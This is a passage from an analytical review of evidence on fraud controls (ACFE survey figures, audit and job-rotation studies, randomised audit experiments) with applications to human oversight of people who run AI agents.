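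| Anti-fraud policy | 65% | $90,000 / $126,000 | 29% | 12 / 15 | 20% |
| Independent audit committee | 69% | $100,000 / $125,000 | 20% | 12 / 15 | 20% |
| Dedicated fraud team | 54% | $100,000 / $125,000 | 20% | 11 / 15 | 27% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 7% | 8 / 12 | 33% |

Loss and duration are not independent evidence, because a thief with more time usually takes more. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted six months or less and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. ACFE divides median loss by median duration to estimate how fast different kinds of fraud cost money. The same division gives about $9,300 a month both with and without surprise audits, as one would expect if the audits led to earlier discovery but had no effect on how fast people stole. The rate is $8,400 a month with management review and $10,300 without it, so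 earlier discovery could account for most, but not all, of the difference in losses.

Some of the other results are harder to attribute to the control itself. A code of conduct can't detect fraud, yet it went with the same 50% difference in losses as surprise audits. Employee support programmes, such as counselling for family or money problems, went with a bigger difference than hotlines did, although frauds lasted 12 months with or without them. ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020) suggests that codes of conduct help by making employees think they are more likely to be caught and by supporting a wider anti-fraud culture. That is possible, but only 12% of the organisations in the 2026 survey had no code of conduct, and an organisation without one probably lacks many other controls too.

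### How the frauds came to light

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. In the 2024 edition, ACFE found that organisations with hotlines were nearly twice as likely as others to detect a fraud through a tip. This is more direct evidence for hotlines than the difference in losses, because hotlines are supposed to work by bringing in tips.

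Some other controls do worse on the same check. External auditors examined the accounts of 83% of the organisations but were the first to detect only 2% of the frauds, though ACFE noted in 2020 that detecting every fraud is not the main purpose of those audits. Automated monitoring was the first to detect 3%, although 49% of the organisations had some kind of data monitoring. If data monitoring really cuts losses by half, it must do so mostly indirectly, for instance by giving internal auditors better leads or discouraging people from stealing.

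ACFE also states that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. Its evidence is that 71% of the employees who gave tips worked for organisations that trained their staff, and 29% did not. But 67% of all surveyed organisations trained their staff, so most tips would have come from trained employees even if training made no difference. After allowing for that, employees in organisations with training were only about 1.2 times as likely to have exposed the fraud.

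ACFE's 2026 edition gives two conflicting sets of median losses by method of detection. The highest median is $890,000 in the bar chart but $500,000 in the statistical table, which covers only 1,044 cases. ACFE does not explain the discrepancy, and the chart and table match in the 2024 edition. In the 2026 table, the median loss was $93,000 for frauds detected through management review, $138,000 each for tips and internal audit, and $500,000 for frauds that the victim learned about from the police. Even if these figures are right, they don't show which methods are most useful, because the police may be more likely to come across large frauds.

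### Weak controls, rank and collusion

ACFE asked each examiner for the main weakness that had allowed the fraud. A third named a lack of internal controls, 19% named override of existing controls, and 18% named a lack of management review. Only 4% named a lack of independent checks or audits. The examiners made these judgements after they knew how the fraud had worked, and the categories overlap. An organisation where one clerk banks the cash and keeps the accounts could count as lacking controls, management review or independent checks.

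The perpetrator's rank makes a bigger difference to the loss than any of the 18 controls.

| Perpetrator | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
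| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Frauds by owners and executives lasted almost three times as long as frauds by employees and cost more than three times as much a month, which together account for the ninefold difference in losses. ACFE suggested in 2020 that people at the top can more easily override controls and often have access to more of the organisation's assets. The survey can't separate the two explanations, though greater access alone would not obviously make a fraud last longer. In 2026, examiners named a poor example from the top as one of the three main weaknesses behind frauds by owners and executives, while a lack of management review took its place for other perpetrators.

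Collusion also goes with larger losses, but in the 2026 survey the median fraud lasted 12 months however many people took part. In 2024, ACFE suggested that people who work together may find it easier to get around separation of duties. If collusion worked mainly by hiding frauds from checks, though, those frauds would probably last longer. Groups may also attempt larger schemes. More than half of the corruption cases involved several people, and corruption usually costs more than simple theft.

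Where separation of duties stops people from stealing alone, there is no fraud to report, and the thefts that remain are more likely to involve collusion. The $55,000 median loss for lone perpetrators therefore doesn't show that one person with too many duties is a minor risk.

### Frauds that the survey leaves out

Every organisation in the survey had a fraud and discovered it. The survey therefore has no information about organisations where a control prevented fraud, or where a fraud is still going on. Management review was in place at 71% of the victims, but this is not the rate at which it fails. To estimate that rate, ACFE would also need to know how many organisations had management review and no fraud.

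These omissions can make a control look better or worse than it is. Suppose five companies have surprise audits and five don't. Each suffers one fraud, and in each group three of the frauds cost $20,000 and two cost $200,000. The companies with surprise audits discover all five frauds, so their median loss is $20,000. The others discover the two large frauds and only one of the small ones, so their median is $200,000. Surprise audits appear to cut losses by 90%, even though the two groups lost the same amount.

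Prevention can have the opposite effect. If surprise audits deterred the three small frauds but not the two large ones, companies with the audits would report a median loss of $200,000. Companies without them would report a median loss of $20,000 if they discovered all five of their frauds. The audits would look harmful even though they had prevented $60,000 in losses.

Separation of duties appears in the 2026 edition only as an item on a checklist for preventing fraud. To find out whether surprise audits can substitute for it, ACFE would have to compare organisations that ran surprise audits with those that didn't, using only organisations that had not separated duties. Its published comparison mixes organisations with and without separate duties, and the benefit of an audit may differ between them. Where duties are separate, an auditor can compare the cashier's deposits with accounts that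 someone else keeps. If the cashier also keeps the accounts, the auditor has to get records from the bank or from customers, and may find less.

The survey also records only whether an organisation had a control, not how well it worked. A company that makes unannounced cash counts every week and one that makes them every other year would both be recorded as having surprise audits.

### Could company size or rank explain the differences?

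Small organisations are much less likely to have these controls. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, 41% had management review, compared with 79% of larger organisations. The figures were 24% and 85% for hotlines, 17% and 58% for data monitoring, 16% and 52% for surprise audits, and 8% and 32% for job rotation or mandatory vacations. Organisations without a given control are therefore disproportionately small, and their losses might differ because of their size.

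Organisation size explains little of the difference in losses, because the median loss varies little with size. It was $126,000 in organisations with fewer than 100 employees, $110,000 in those with 100 to 999, $100,000 in those with 1,000 to 9,999, and $123,000 in the largest. About 22% of the organisations were in the smallest group. The figures above imply that this group made up roughly 13% of organisations with management review and 44% of those without it. If only size mattered, the median losses would be about $112,000 with management review and $117,000 without it, a difference of 4%, whereas the actual difference was 55%. For hotlines, the same calculation gives about 7%, compared with an actual difference of 33%. Medians do not combine exactly in this way, but the error is unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion.

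Differences in organisation size could even make ACFE's figures understate the benefit of controls. Small organisations have less money to steal, which should reduce their losses, and fewer controls, which may increase them. If these two effects roughly cancel out, a comparison between organisations of equal size would show a larger benefit.

The perpetrator's rank is a more serious problem. In its 2024 edition, ACFE reported a median loss of $100,000 at organisations with fraud training for managers and executives and $200,000 at those without it, a difference of 50%. When ACFE compared perpetrators of the same rank, the difference was about 17% for employees ($50,000 with training and $60,000 without) and for managers ($155,000 and $187,000). It was close to 50% only for owners and executives ($315,000 and $600,000), who committed 19% of the frauds.

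A likely explanation is that owners and executives committed a larger share of the frauds in organisations without training. Part of the 50% would then reflect the rank of the people committing fraud. The same could be true of management review or surprise audits, but ACFE has not published those comparisons by rank.

Organisations also tend to use several of these controls together. One that pays for surprise audits probably has a hotline, an internal audit department and trained staff as well, so a simple comparison for any one control includes the effects of the others. In ACFE's 2024 figures, the median loss was $200,000 in organisations with neither a hotline nor training, $126,000 in those with only a hotline, and $100,000 in those with both. A hotline without training therefore went with a 37% lower loss, compared with 50% in the simple comparison for hotlines. Even the 37% may include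 the effects of other controls.

Industry may also matter. In the 2026 survey, frauds in banking and financial services, which made up 439 of the 2,402 cases, lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 months overall. The median was also 8 months at organisations with surprise audits and at those with job rotation or mandatory vacations. If banks are more likely than other organisations to use these controls, some of the controls' apparent benefit could come from other things banks do, such as reconciling accounts every day. Studies that adjust for such differences, and experiments that assign monitoring at random, can better separate these explanations.

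### Which rankings hold from one edition to the next

Chance alone could reorder much of the 2026 ranking. ACFE doesn't publish margins of error, but its quartiles allow a rough estimate. If the logarithms of the losses follow a normal distribution, quartiles of $22,000 and $600,000 imply a standard deviation of about 2.45 in natural logarithms. The standard error of the median log loss across *n* cases is then about 1.25 × 2.45 / √*n*. ACFE's breakdown of losses by size covers about 2,100 cases. If the comparisons of controls cover a similar number, the 95% ranges are roughly as follows.

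| Control | Difference in median loss | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Management review | 55% lower | 40% to 66% lower |
| Surprise audits | 50% lower | 35% to 62% lower |
| Hotline | 33% lower | 10% to 50% lower |
| Independent audit committee | 20% lower | 40% lower to 6% higher |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 7% lower | 37% lower to 35% higher |

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results on management review and surprise audits, but the survey doesn't show which of the two goes with smaller losses. The results on audit committees and whistleblower rewards are consistent with no difference at all. These ranges account only for chance, not for differences between organisations.

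Examiners also seem to round their estimates. In 2020, for 16 of the 18 controls, the median loss among organisations with the control was exactly $100,000. Among organisations without the control, it was often exactly $150,000 or $200,000. The median loss with a control therefore tended to be either 33% or 50% lower than without it, depending on which round number was the median for organisations without it. In the 2026 edition, the median for organisations with the control is still exactly $100,000 for nine of the 18 controls.

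Comparing editions is a better test, since each uses a new set of cases. The table uses ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2022* (2022) and the editions immediately before and after it to show how much lower the median loss was in organisations with each control.

| Control | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 50% | 33% | 60% | 55% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 33% | 47% | 50% | 53% |
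| Surprise audits | 33% | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Hotline | 49% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Code of conduct | 51% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| External audit of financial statements | 46% | 33% | 52% | 33% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 23% | 54% | 23% | 49% |
| Independent audit committee | 33% | 27% | 27% | 20% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 2% | 5% | 24% | 7% |

Management review, data monitoring, surprise audits and hotlines were each associated with losses at least a third lower in all four editions. Whistleblower rewards had the smallest difference in losses in three editions and the second smallest in the other. Job rotation and mandatory vacation, which ACFE treats as one control, had the largest difference in 2022 and the smallest in 2024, so a single edition isn't enough to rank it.

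The results for duration are steadier. Organisations with surprise audits found their frauds after 8 to 11 months in every edition, while those without took 16 to 18 months. Organisations with job rotation or mandatory vacations took 8 or 9 months, though the figure for those without fell from 18 months in 2020 to 12 in 2026. The evidence that these two controls go with earlier discovery is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much money they save.

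Agreement between editions doesn't rule out a bias they all share. ACFE used much the same method each time and surveyed the same profession. If well-run companies tend to have both surprise audits and small losses, the pattern will reappear every two years whether or not the audits reduce losses.

### What applies to a lone operator of an AI system

The closest match to ACFE's cases is an employee who alone runs an AI agent for a company and could use it to steal, for example by having it refund purchases to the employee's own card. The survey doesn't cover a sole trader who uses an agent to cheat customers, because the victim of occupational fraud is the organisation. It also doesn't cover an agent that makes faulty payments nobody intended. Earlier discovery would limit the damage in those cases too, but the size of the differences ACFE found may depend partly on people's fear of getting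 caught.

Most of the controls with the best results need another person. Management review needs a manager who understands the work, and a surprise audit needs an auditor whose arrival the operator can't predict. A company could supply both for an employee who runs an agent, but a self-employed operator would have to hire someone. ACFE's figures don't show whether a few hours of outside help would achieve as much as an internal audit department.

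Mandatory vacations need a replacement, who does the absent person's job and may notice what that person was hiding. In the 2026 survey, 12% of perpetrators had been unwilling to share their duties or had other problems with control, and frauds by people who refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000. An operator could hand an agent and its logs to another engineer for two weeks a year. The replacement would need full access to the agent's permissions and payment records, and the operator would have to lose login access for those two weeks, because otherwise they could keep hiding the problem remotely.

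Customers, suppliers and other outsiders gave about 34% of the tips in the 2026 survey, so they exposed roughly 15% of all the frauds, about as many as internal audit did. Even without colleagues, a lone operator can get tips by giving customers an easy way to report a wrong refund or a strange message from the agent. Reports that go only to the operator will help with honest mistakes, but reports of the operator's own misconduct need to reach someone else, such as the operator's client or employer.

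A person working alone can run data monitoring more easily than any other control on ACFE's list, since software can compare every payment with a set of rules. But that person could also switch the software off or change the records it reads. ACFE found that in only 11% of the frauds did the perpetrator not try to conceal anything. In 28% the perpetrator altered electronic documents or files, and in 17% deleted or withheld them. Monitoring therefore works against a dishonest operator only if the operator can't change the records.

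ACFE's 2020 edition has the most direct comparison between small and large organisations. Examiners named a lack of controls as the main weakness in 43% of frauds in organisations with fewer than 100 employees and 28% of those in larger ones. They named override in 12% of frauds in the smaller organisations and 20% in the larger ones. They also named a lack of controls more often when one person acted alone (37%) than when several colluded (27%). This gives a small business with no check on its AI operator some reason to put a basic control in place before worrying about how someone might defeat it.

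Large AI developers, by contrast, can afford most of the 18 controls, but the people with the strongest reasons to release a model may be executives who can override those controls. The survey's results on rank suggest that the largest and longest frauds occur at this level, but the survey offers little guidance on what to do about them. The listed control most clearly aimed at senior management is an independent audit committee, and the 20% difference in losses associated with it could be due to chance.

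## Company records: studies that hold other differences constant

ACFE's simple comparisons can't separate the effect of one control from the effects of others that the same organisation uses. A regression estimates how losses vary with one control among organisations that are alike in everything else the researchers measured, such as size and other controls. It can't adjust for things they didn't measure, such as managers' honesty, or for frauds that nobody discovered.

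Few researchers have run regressions on fraud losses that hold other differences constant. In the most direct test, hotlines and surprise audits were still associated with much smaller losses. Two studies of bank lending are closer to the case of an AI operator who is also the overseer, because the same loan officers made and monitored the loans. In Argentina, officers reported more honestly when they expected a successor. In India, officers seem to have taken less care when their successor could do little to check their work.

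### Several controls in one regression

Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue (2015), in *Cutting fraud losses in Canadian organizations*, tested six controls on Canadian fraud cases that ACFE had helped to collect. Hotlines, regular fraud training, surprise audits and internal audits were each associated with smaller losses when tested separately. When the researchers put these four into one model with external audits and background checks, only hotlines and surprise audits remained statistically significant. The median loss was 54% lower with a hotline and 69% lower with surprise audits.

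Both differences are larger than in any of ACFE's last four global surveys, though the cases come from another time and place. Training and internal audits may have looked useful when examined separately mainly because organisations that had them also had hotlines or surprise audits. A hotline or a surprise audit can expose a fraud at a time the perpetrator did not choose, which could explain why both did better than scheduled audits, though the regression doesn't test that explanation.

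The perpetrator's rank could still distort these estimates. In *Thieves from within* (2012), the same two researchers found that the perpetrator's position and the presence of accomplices helped to explain losses in ACFE's 2006 Canadian survey. A model that adjusts only for other controls would not account for these factors. A few very large frauds could also strongly influence the estimates. *An analysis of the victims of occupational fraud* (Peltier-Rivest, 2009) reported a median loss of C$187,500 and a mean of C$1,142,494 in the same survey.

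The adjustment also doesn't account for undiscovered frauds. Holtfreter's *Determinants of fraud losses in nonprofit organizations* (2008), a study of 128 non-profits, shows how they can mislead. Women at first appeared to be responsible for larger losses. Further analysis showed that organisations with more controls were detecting frauds by men, and that those frauds cost more. If better controls uncover larger frauds, a regression on discovered losses can make good controls look harmful.

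*The effectiveness of fraud detection instruments in not-for-profit organizations* (Kummer, Singh and Best, 2015) looked at detection instead of losses. The researchers surveyed non-profits in Australia and New Zealand about nine instruments and found that most were not associated with more detection. The three exceptions were fraud control policies, whistle-blower policies and fraud risk registers, which are lists of the frauds an organisation might suffer. However, the researchers used contingency tables, which count how many organisations with and without each instrument had detected a fraud but do not hold other differences constant.

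The finding that a policy document detects fraud better than most other tools is also odd. The same researchers suggested a possible reason a year earlier. In *The effect of fraud on risk management in not-for-profit organizations*, Kummer, Singh and Best (2014) used survey data from 652 organisations and concluded that organisations seem to learn to choose better controls after suffering a fraud. Some non-profits may therefore have written a fraud policy because they had already detected a fraud.

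None of these studies gives an adjusted figure for management review or data monitoring, the two controls with the largest differences in ACFE's 2026 survey. They also don't test what happens when an organisation uses a hotline or surprise audits because it can't separate duties.

### Material weaknesses and later fraud

Studies of listed companies can establish whether an auditor's opinion or the exposure of a fraud came first, because both have dates. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) examines whether a material weakness, a serious gap in controls that auditors look for under AS 2201, predicts accounting fraud by top managers. Ge and McVay (2005) note that the PCAOB's 2004 standard set the threshold for a material weakness at "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement. The threshold today is a reasonable possibility.

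The researchers collected 14,093 annual audit opinions on internal control at larger US listed companies, for financial years ending between November 2004 and December 2007. Auditors reported at least one material weakness in 1,488 of them. The researchers then searched settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions for frauds that became public in the three years after each opinion. They found 127 cases, and 115 of these named the chief executive or the chief financial officer as a participant.

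About 1.6% of the opinions preceded a fraud revelation. After the researchers adjusted for company size, losses, sales growth, mergers and other traits, a revelation was 1.24 percentage points more likely where the auditor had reported a material weakness. They also paired 1,406 opinions that reported a weakness with 1,406 from similar companies that never had one. Fraud came to light after 2.49% of the first group (about 35 opinions) and 0.92% of the second (about 13), a ratio of 2.7. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.4 to 5.

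Donelson and colleagues favour the explanation that control weaknesses lead to fraud by making it easier for managers to manipulate any account, rather than by leaving a particular account unguarded. Weaknesses in company-wide controls, such as those over journal entries, the competence of accounting staff or the conduct of senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process did not. Of 27 frauds already under way when an auditor reported a weakness, only five were in the area of that weakness. A weakness might also just be a sign of managers who care little about honest reporting. But if that were the whole explanation, weaknesses should also have predicted frauds that began after the auditor's report, and they did not.

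Another possibility is that reporting a weakness attracts investigators, who then find frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The researchers read the legal complaints in the 36 frauds that followed a reported weakness. Only three mentioned the weakness, and the result held without those three. Companies with weaknesses also had more of the accounting patterns that tend to accompany fraud, such as unusual accruals, whether or not anyone had exposed a fraud. These findings make extra detection a less likely explanation, but the accounting patterns are only an indirect sign of fraud.

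These results suggest that controls have some use even when executives are willing to override them. They are much less useful for judging an individual company. More than 97% of the matched opinions that reported a weakness were not followed by a fraud revelation within three years, and 91 of the 127 frauds followed no such report. It was also hard to tell whether a company had fixed a weakness. In 18 of the 35 matched cases with a weakness and a later fraud, the auditor had since given the company's controls a clean opinion, and these frauds took longer to come to light than the rest. The researchers suggest that some managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the problem.

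For an AI company, the closest equivalent of a company-wide weakness is that nobody can question the executives who decide on a release. Better checks on one product's logs would not fix this. An internal audit team might, but *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* found that internal auditors monitor financial reporting effectively only when they are both competent and independent. This supports the PCAOB's rule that neither competence nor objectivity can make up for a lack of the other.

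### Loan officers who rated their own loans

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer both recommended how much to lend to a set of small and medium-sized firms and gave each firm a monthly risk rating. A bad rating warned the bank, but it also suggested that the officer had lent unwisely or managed the loan badly. An engineer who runs an AI agent and reports on its faults has a similar reason to avoid reporting them.

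The bank's policy recommended that an officer handle a firm for no more than three years. In the first two and a half years, the chance of a handover in any month was below 5%. An officer who reached month 34 had a 58% chance of handing the firm to a colleague within the next three months. The date depended on when the officer had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing. Officers could therefore predict the handover, and the researchers could separate its effect from changes in the firm's health.

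The bank's records covered 1,248 firms and 100 officers from December 1997 to December 2004, though the main analysis stops at the end of 2001. Argentina's central bank also published the ratings that other banks gave the same firms. If a firm's finances deteriorated, the other banks' ratings should have changed too. The researchers could therefore ask how much an officer's rating added to what the other banks' ratings predicted.

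Officers rated firms 1, 2 or 3, with 1 the safest. At the end of an officer's first year with a firm, firms rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year this difference had fallen to zero, so the choice between 1 and 2 gave the bank no additional information. By the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the difference had risen to 28 points. Ratings became more optimistic over the first two years, and in the third the officers downgraded the firms that were more likely to default.

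The officers probably knew about the problems earlier. Every month they had to collect information on accounts, collateral and repayment history, and the computer rating that the bank calculated from it was equally informative throughout. The officers' own ratings also became more informative among those who ended up keeping their firms, so expecting a handover was enough to improve them.

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the change through the officers' reputations. A good officer is more likely to make sound loans and more likely to notice a bad one. Admitting to a bad loan therefore harms the officer's reputation as a lender but helps their reputation as a monitor. If the harm outweighs the benefit, an officer whom nobody checks will stay silent.

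A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how a successor changes this. Suppose the bank thinks an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled officers make sound loans 70% of the time and notice 65% of bad ones. For unskilled officers, the figures are 30% and 35%. The bank expects officers to report what they notice, and uses Bayes' rule to update its opinion of them.

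| What the officer does about a bad loan | What happens next | Chance, in the bank's view, that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it | The bank learns of it from the officer | 44% |
| Stays silent | Nobody else checks | 52% |
| Stays silent | A successor checks and reports it | 19% |
| Stays silent | A successor checks and misses it | 59% |

Without a successor, the officer does better by staying silent (52%) than by reporting the bad loan (44%). A successor has no reason to protect the loan because they had no part in making it. A successor of unknown skill would notice the bad loan half the time, which lowers the average for silence to 39% and makes reporting the better choice.

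The officers' careers fit this account. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. When a successor exposed the bad news instead, the harm to the first officer's career was several times larger. Successors who reported bad news within six months of taking over saw no such harm. They seldom had any to report, because officers made about ten times as many downgrades in the six months before the expected handover as in the six months after it. Officers in the oldest quarter, whose reputations were already established, did not change their ratings as a handover approached.

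This is strong evidence that expecting another person's scrutiny can make self-reports more honest, though it comes from one bank. It also shows that the effect is brief under a fixed schedule, since the bank's ratings became uninformative in the second year even though the rotation rule was always in force. The researchers couldn't tell how officers would have behaved without any rule, or whether more frequent rotation would have been worth the lost knowledge of borrowers. They suggest that handovers at random times could keep up the incentive with less of that loss.

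A company could apply the same idea to an engineer who runs an AI agent by having another engineer take over at an unannounced time. It would have to be more lenient about faults the first engineer had reported than about faults the second uncovered, and not blame the second for finding them. A self-employed operator has no employer to compare their account with a second engineer's, but a client could commission a similar review.

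### When the successor cannot check

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) shows what can go wrong with rotation. It examined crop loans at a state-owned Indian bank that also moved its officers after about three years. The farmers kept no accounts, so officers had to judge them largely on impressions that a successor couldn't verify. Every loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so an officer near the end of a posting knew that a successor would be in place by then.

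Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. Loans also did worse when the officer was due to leave but stayed, so the disruption of a handover can't fully explain the pattern. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that departing officers chose borrowers with less care because the bank couldn't tell whether they or their successors were to blame for a default.

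Where the bank did have a reliable record, rotation still encouraged care. Officers near the end of a posting were less likely to lend to people who had defaulted on an earlier loan, because a successor could look up the default. Rotation can therefore improve work that leaves evidence while harming work that doesn't. When someone new takes over running an AI agent, they can recalculate last month's refunds from bank records, but they may have no way to know how carefully the previous operator considered a warning before dismissing it.

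*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, a 2026 theoretical paper with no data of its own, describes how such gaps can build up in Britain's health service. In its account, managers change jobs often and inherit files that record the outcomes of earlier complaints but not the investigations. "Unsubstantiated" may mean that a manager investigated and found nothing, or that nobody investigated. Successors who can't tell the difference give less weight to the next complaint. An AI team's handover file has the same weakness if it lists alerts as closed without the evidence for closing them.

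Rotating the people who do the checking also has drawbacks. Many large American companies move internal auditors into management jobs. For *Rotational internal audit programs and financial reporting quality*, Christ, Masli and colleagues (2015) interviewed 11 heads of internal audit and two audit committee chairs, then tested their findings against company data. Financial reporting was worse at companies that rotated their auditors in this way. Stable leadership of the audit team and closer oversight by the audit committee or management reduced the harm. This is a rare direct test of compensating controls, but the controls compensated for inexperienced or conflicted auditors, not for a lack of separate duties.

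Replacing the person who leads an outside audit may matter more than replacing the audit firm. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* examines a rule that makes companies change both, and attributes any benefit mainly to the new partner in charge of the audit. It leaves open whether changing only the partner would work as well.

### Compulsory leave

Compulsory leave is a short rotation, and bank regulators have recommended it for decades. In *Two-Week Absence Policy* (1985), a letter answering an enquiry, California's bank regulator reasoned that an embezzler usually has to be present all the time to alter records and answer customers' questions. No state law required the two weeks, but the regulator considered them sound banking. ThePrint's *Why RBI wants banks to send staff in sensitive roles on 10 days...* reports that India's central bank has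 gone further and told banks to send staff in sensitive jobs on leave without warning, and links the decision to a fraud of about 140 billion rupees at Punjab National Bank.

No study that adjusts for other differences between organisations appears to have tested compulsory leave, and ACFE's survey counts it together with job rotation. The reasoning behind compulsory leave is plausible, and some well-known frauds came to light while an employee was away. The loan officer studies are only indirect evidence, because an officer who returns after two weeks still has the job and can still be blamed for problems, and a stand-in has little time to learn what a normal month looks like. A bank could measure the effect by choosing leave dates at random and recording what the stand-ins find.

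## Field experiments: what happened when monitoring was changed at random

The organisations in the fraud surveys and company records chose their own controls, so whatever led them to choose those controls could also explain their smaller losses. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding at random which sites will have an audit. The audited and unaudited sites should then be alike on average in size, honesty and everything else, including what nobody measured. Any later difference between them must come from either the audit or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

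In two of the experiments, researchers sent engineers or technicians to measure what had happened, whether or not anyone suspected wrongdoing. They did this because random assignment doesn't uncover hidden fraud, which also distorts the surveys. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) found that the certainty of a government audit cut missing money in Indonesian road projects by about 30%. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit once the factories no longer chose or paid them and someone checked a sample of their readings.

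### Certain audits and fuller meetings in Indonesia

Olken studied 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme. An elected village team bought the materials, hired the workers, built the road and reported on its own spending. This put it in much the same position as an engineer who runs an AI agent and writes the only report on it. The team had to present its accounts at an open village meeting before receiving the next instalment, but most of the 30 to 50 people who usually came belonged to the village elite.

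A random draw assigned 283 villages to a guaranteed audit by the government's audit agency. The other 325 kept the usual audit chance of about 4%. Villages learned of the audit after they had settled the road's design and budget but before they bought anything. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so an official caught stealing mainly risked public shame, having to return the money, and losing the next election.

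To estimate what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes in it, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the layers of material. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and asked workers about their wages. Some sand always blows away, so the team also built four short test roads from known quantities to learn how much material normally disappears. Missing spending was then

ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost),

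which is zero when the two costs agree. It averaged 0.277 in villages without the certain audit and 0.192 in villages with it. In other words, about 24% of the reported money was missing from a typical village in the first group and about 17% in the second.

The difference of 0.085, or 8.5 points, has a standard error of 4.4 points, so the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to about 17 points. Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 4.8 to 9.1 points, and Olken estimates the reduction at about eight points. Inexpensive aspects of quality, such as how well the team had compacted the road, did not explain the result, which suggests that villages stole less rather than finding better builders.

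The engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits. Villages that had already been audited once during construction did no better than those still waiting for their first audit, so expecting an audit seems to have been enough. Because the audits worked by deterrence, the result is more relevant to an AI operator's own conduct than to an agent's errors.

A lot of money went missing even when a village was certain to be audited. The auditors found faults in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half of the villages had not kept the spending ledger properly, and 38% had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers. These findings could embarrass an official but seldom proved theft. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending in those villages fell to about 6 points.

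He also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. In Java, attending a meeting uninvited is rude, and the village head normally decides who gets an invitation. In some villages, chosen at random, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, and in others they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation. Attendance rose by 11 to 15 people, and villagers filled in about 140 forms per meeting. The table gives the change in missing spending, in points.

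| What the researchers added | Main road costs | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Chance could easily account for most of these figures. The exceptions are the audits' effect on main road costs and the invitations' effect on labour. For each of these, a difference as large as the one observed would occur about 6% of the time if the measure had no effect.

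Invitations probably reduced missing wages because the workers who came to the meetings wanted their own pay. Missing rocks harmed everyone a little, so nobody had much reason to argue about them. Ignorance doesn't explain the difference, since villagers' suspicions, if anything, tracked problems with materials better than missing wages. Complaints to the operator of an AI agent may follow the same pattern. A customer who gets the wrong refund will complain, but if an agent slightly overpays every supplier, nobody it harms is likely to report it.

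Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. The audits also made the roads last longer, and Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

Unlike the Indonesian auditors, who worked for the central government, auditors in Gujarat depended for business on the factories they examined. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The rules already included some safeguards. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

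These safeguards achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. So some auditors probably hadn't taken all the readings they reported. Auditors reported airborne particles above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while technicians who repeated the measurements found them above it at 59%. Auditors reported levels just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) at 73% of plants, while technicians found such levels at 19%.

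The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need such an audit, and ran through 2009 and 2010. By lot, 233 of the plants entered a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
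- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, technicians also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual compliance in both groups. The figures below are derived from their regression and cover eight pollutants.

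| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to technicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

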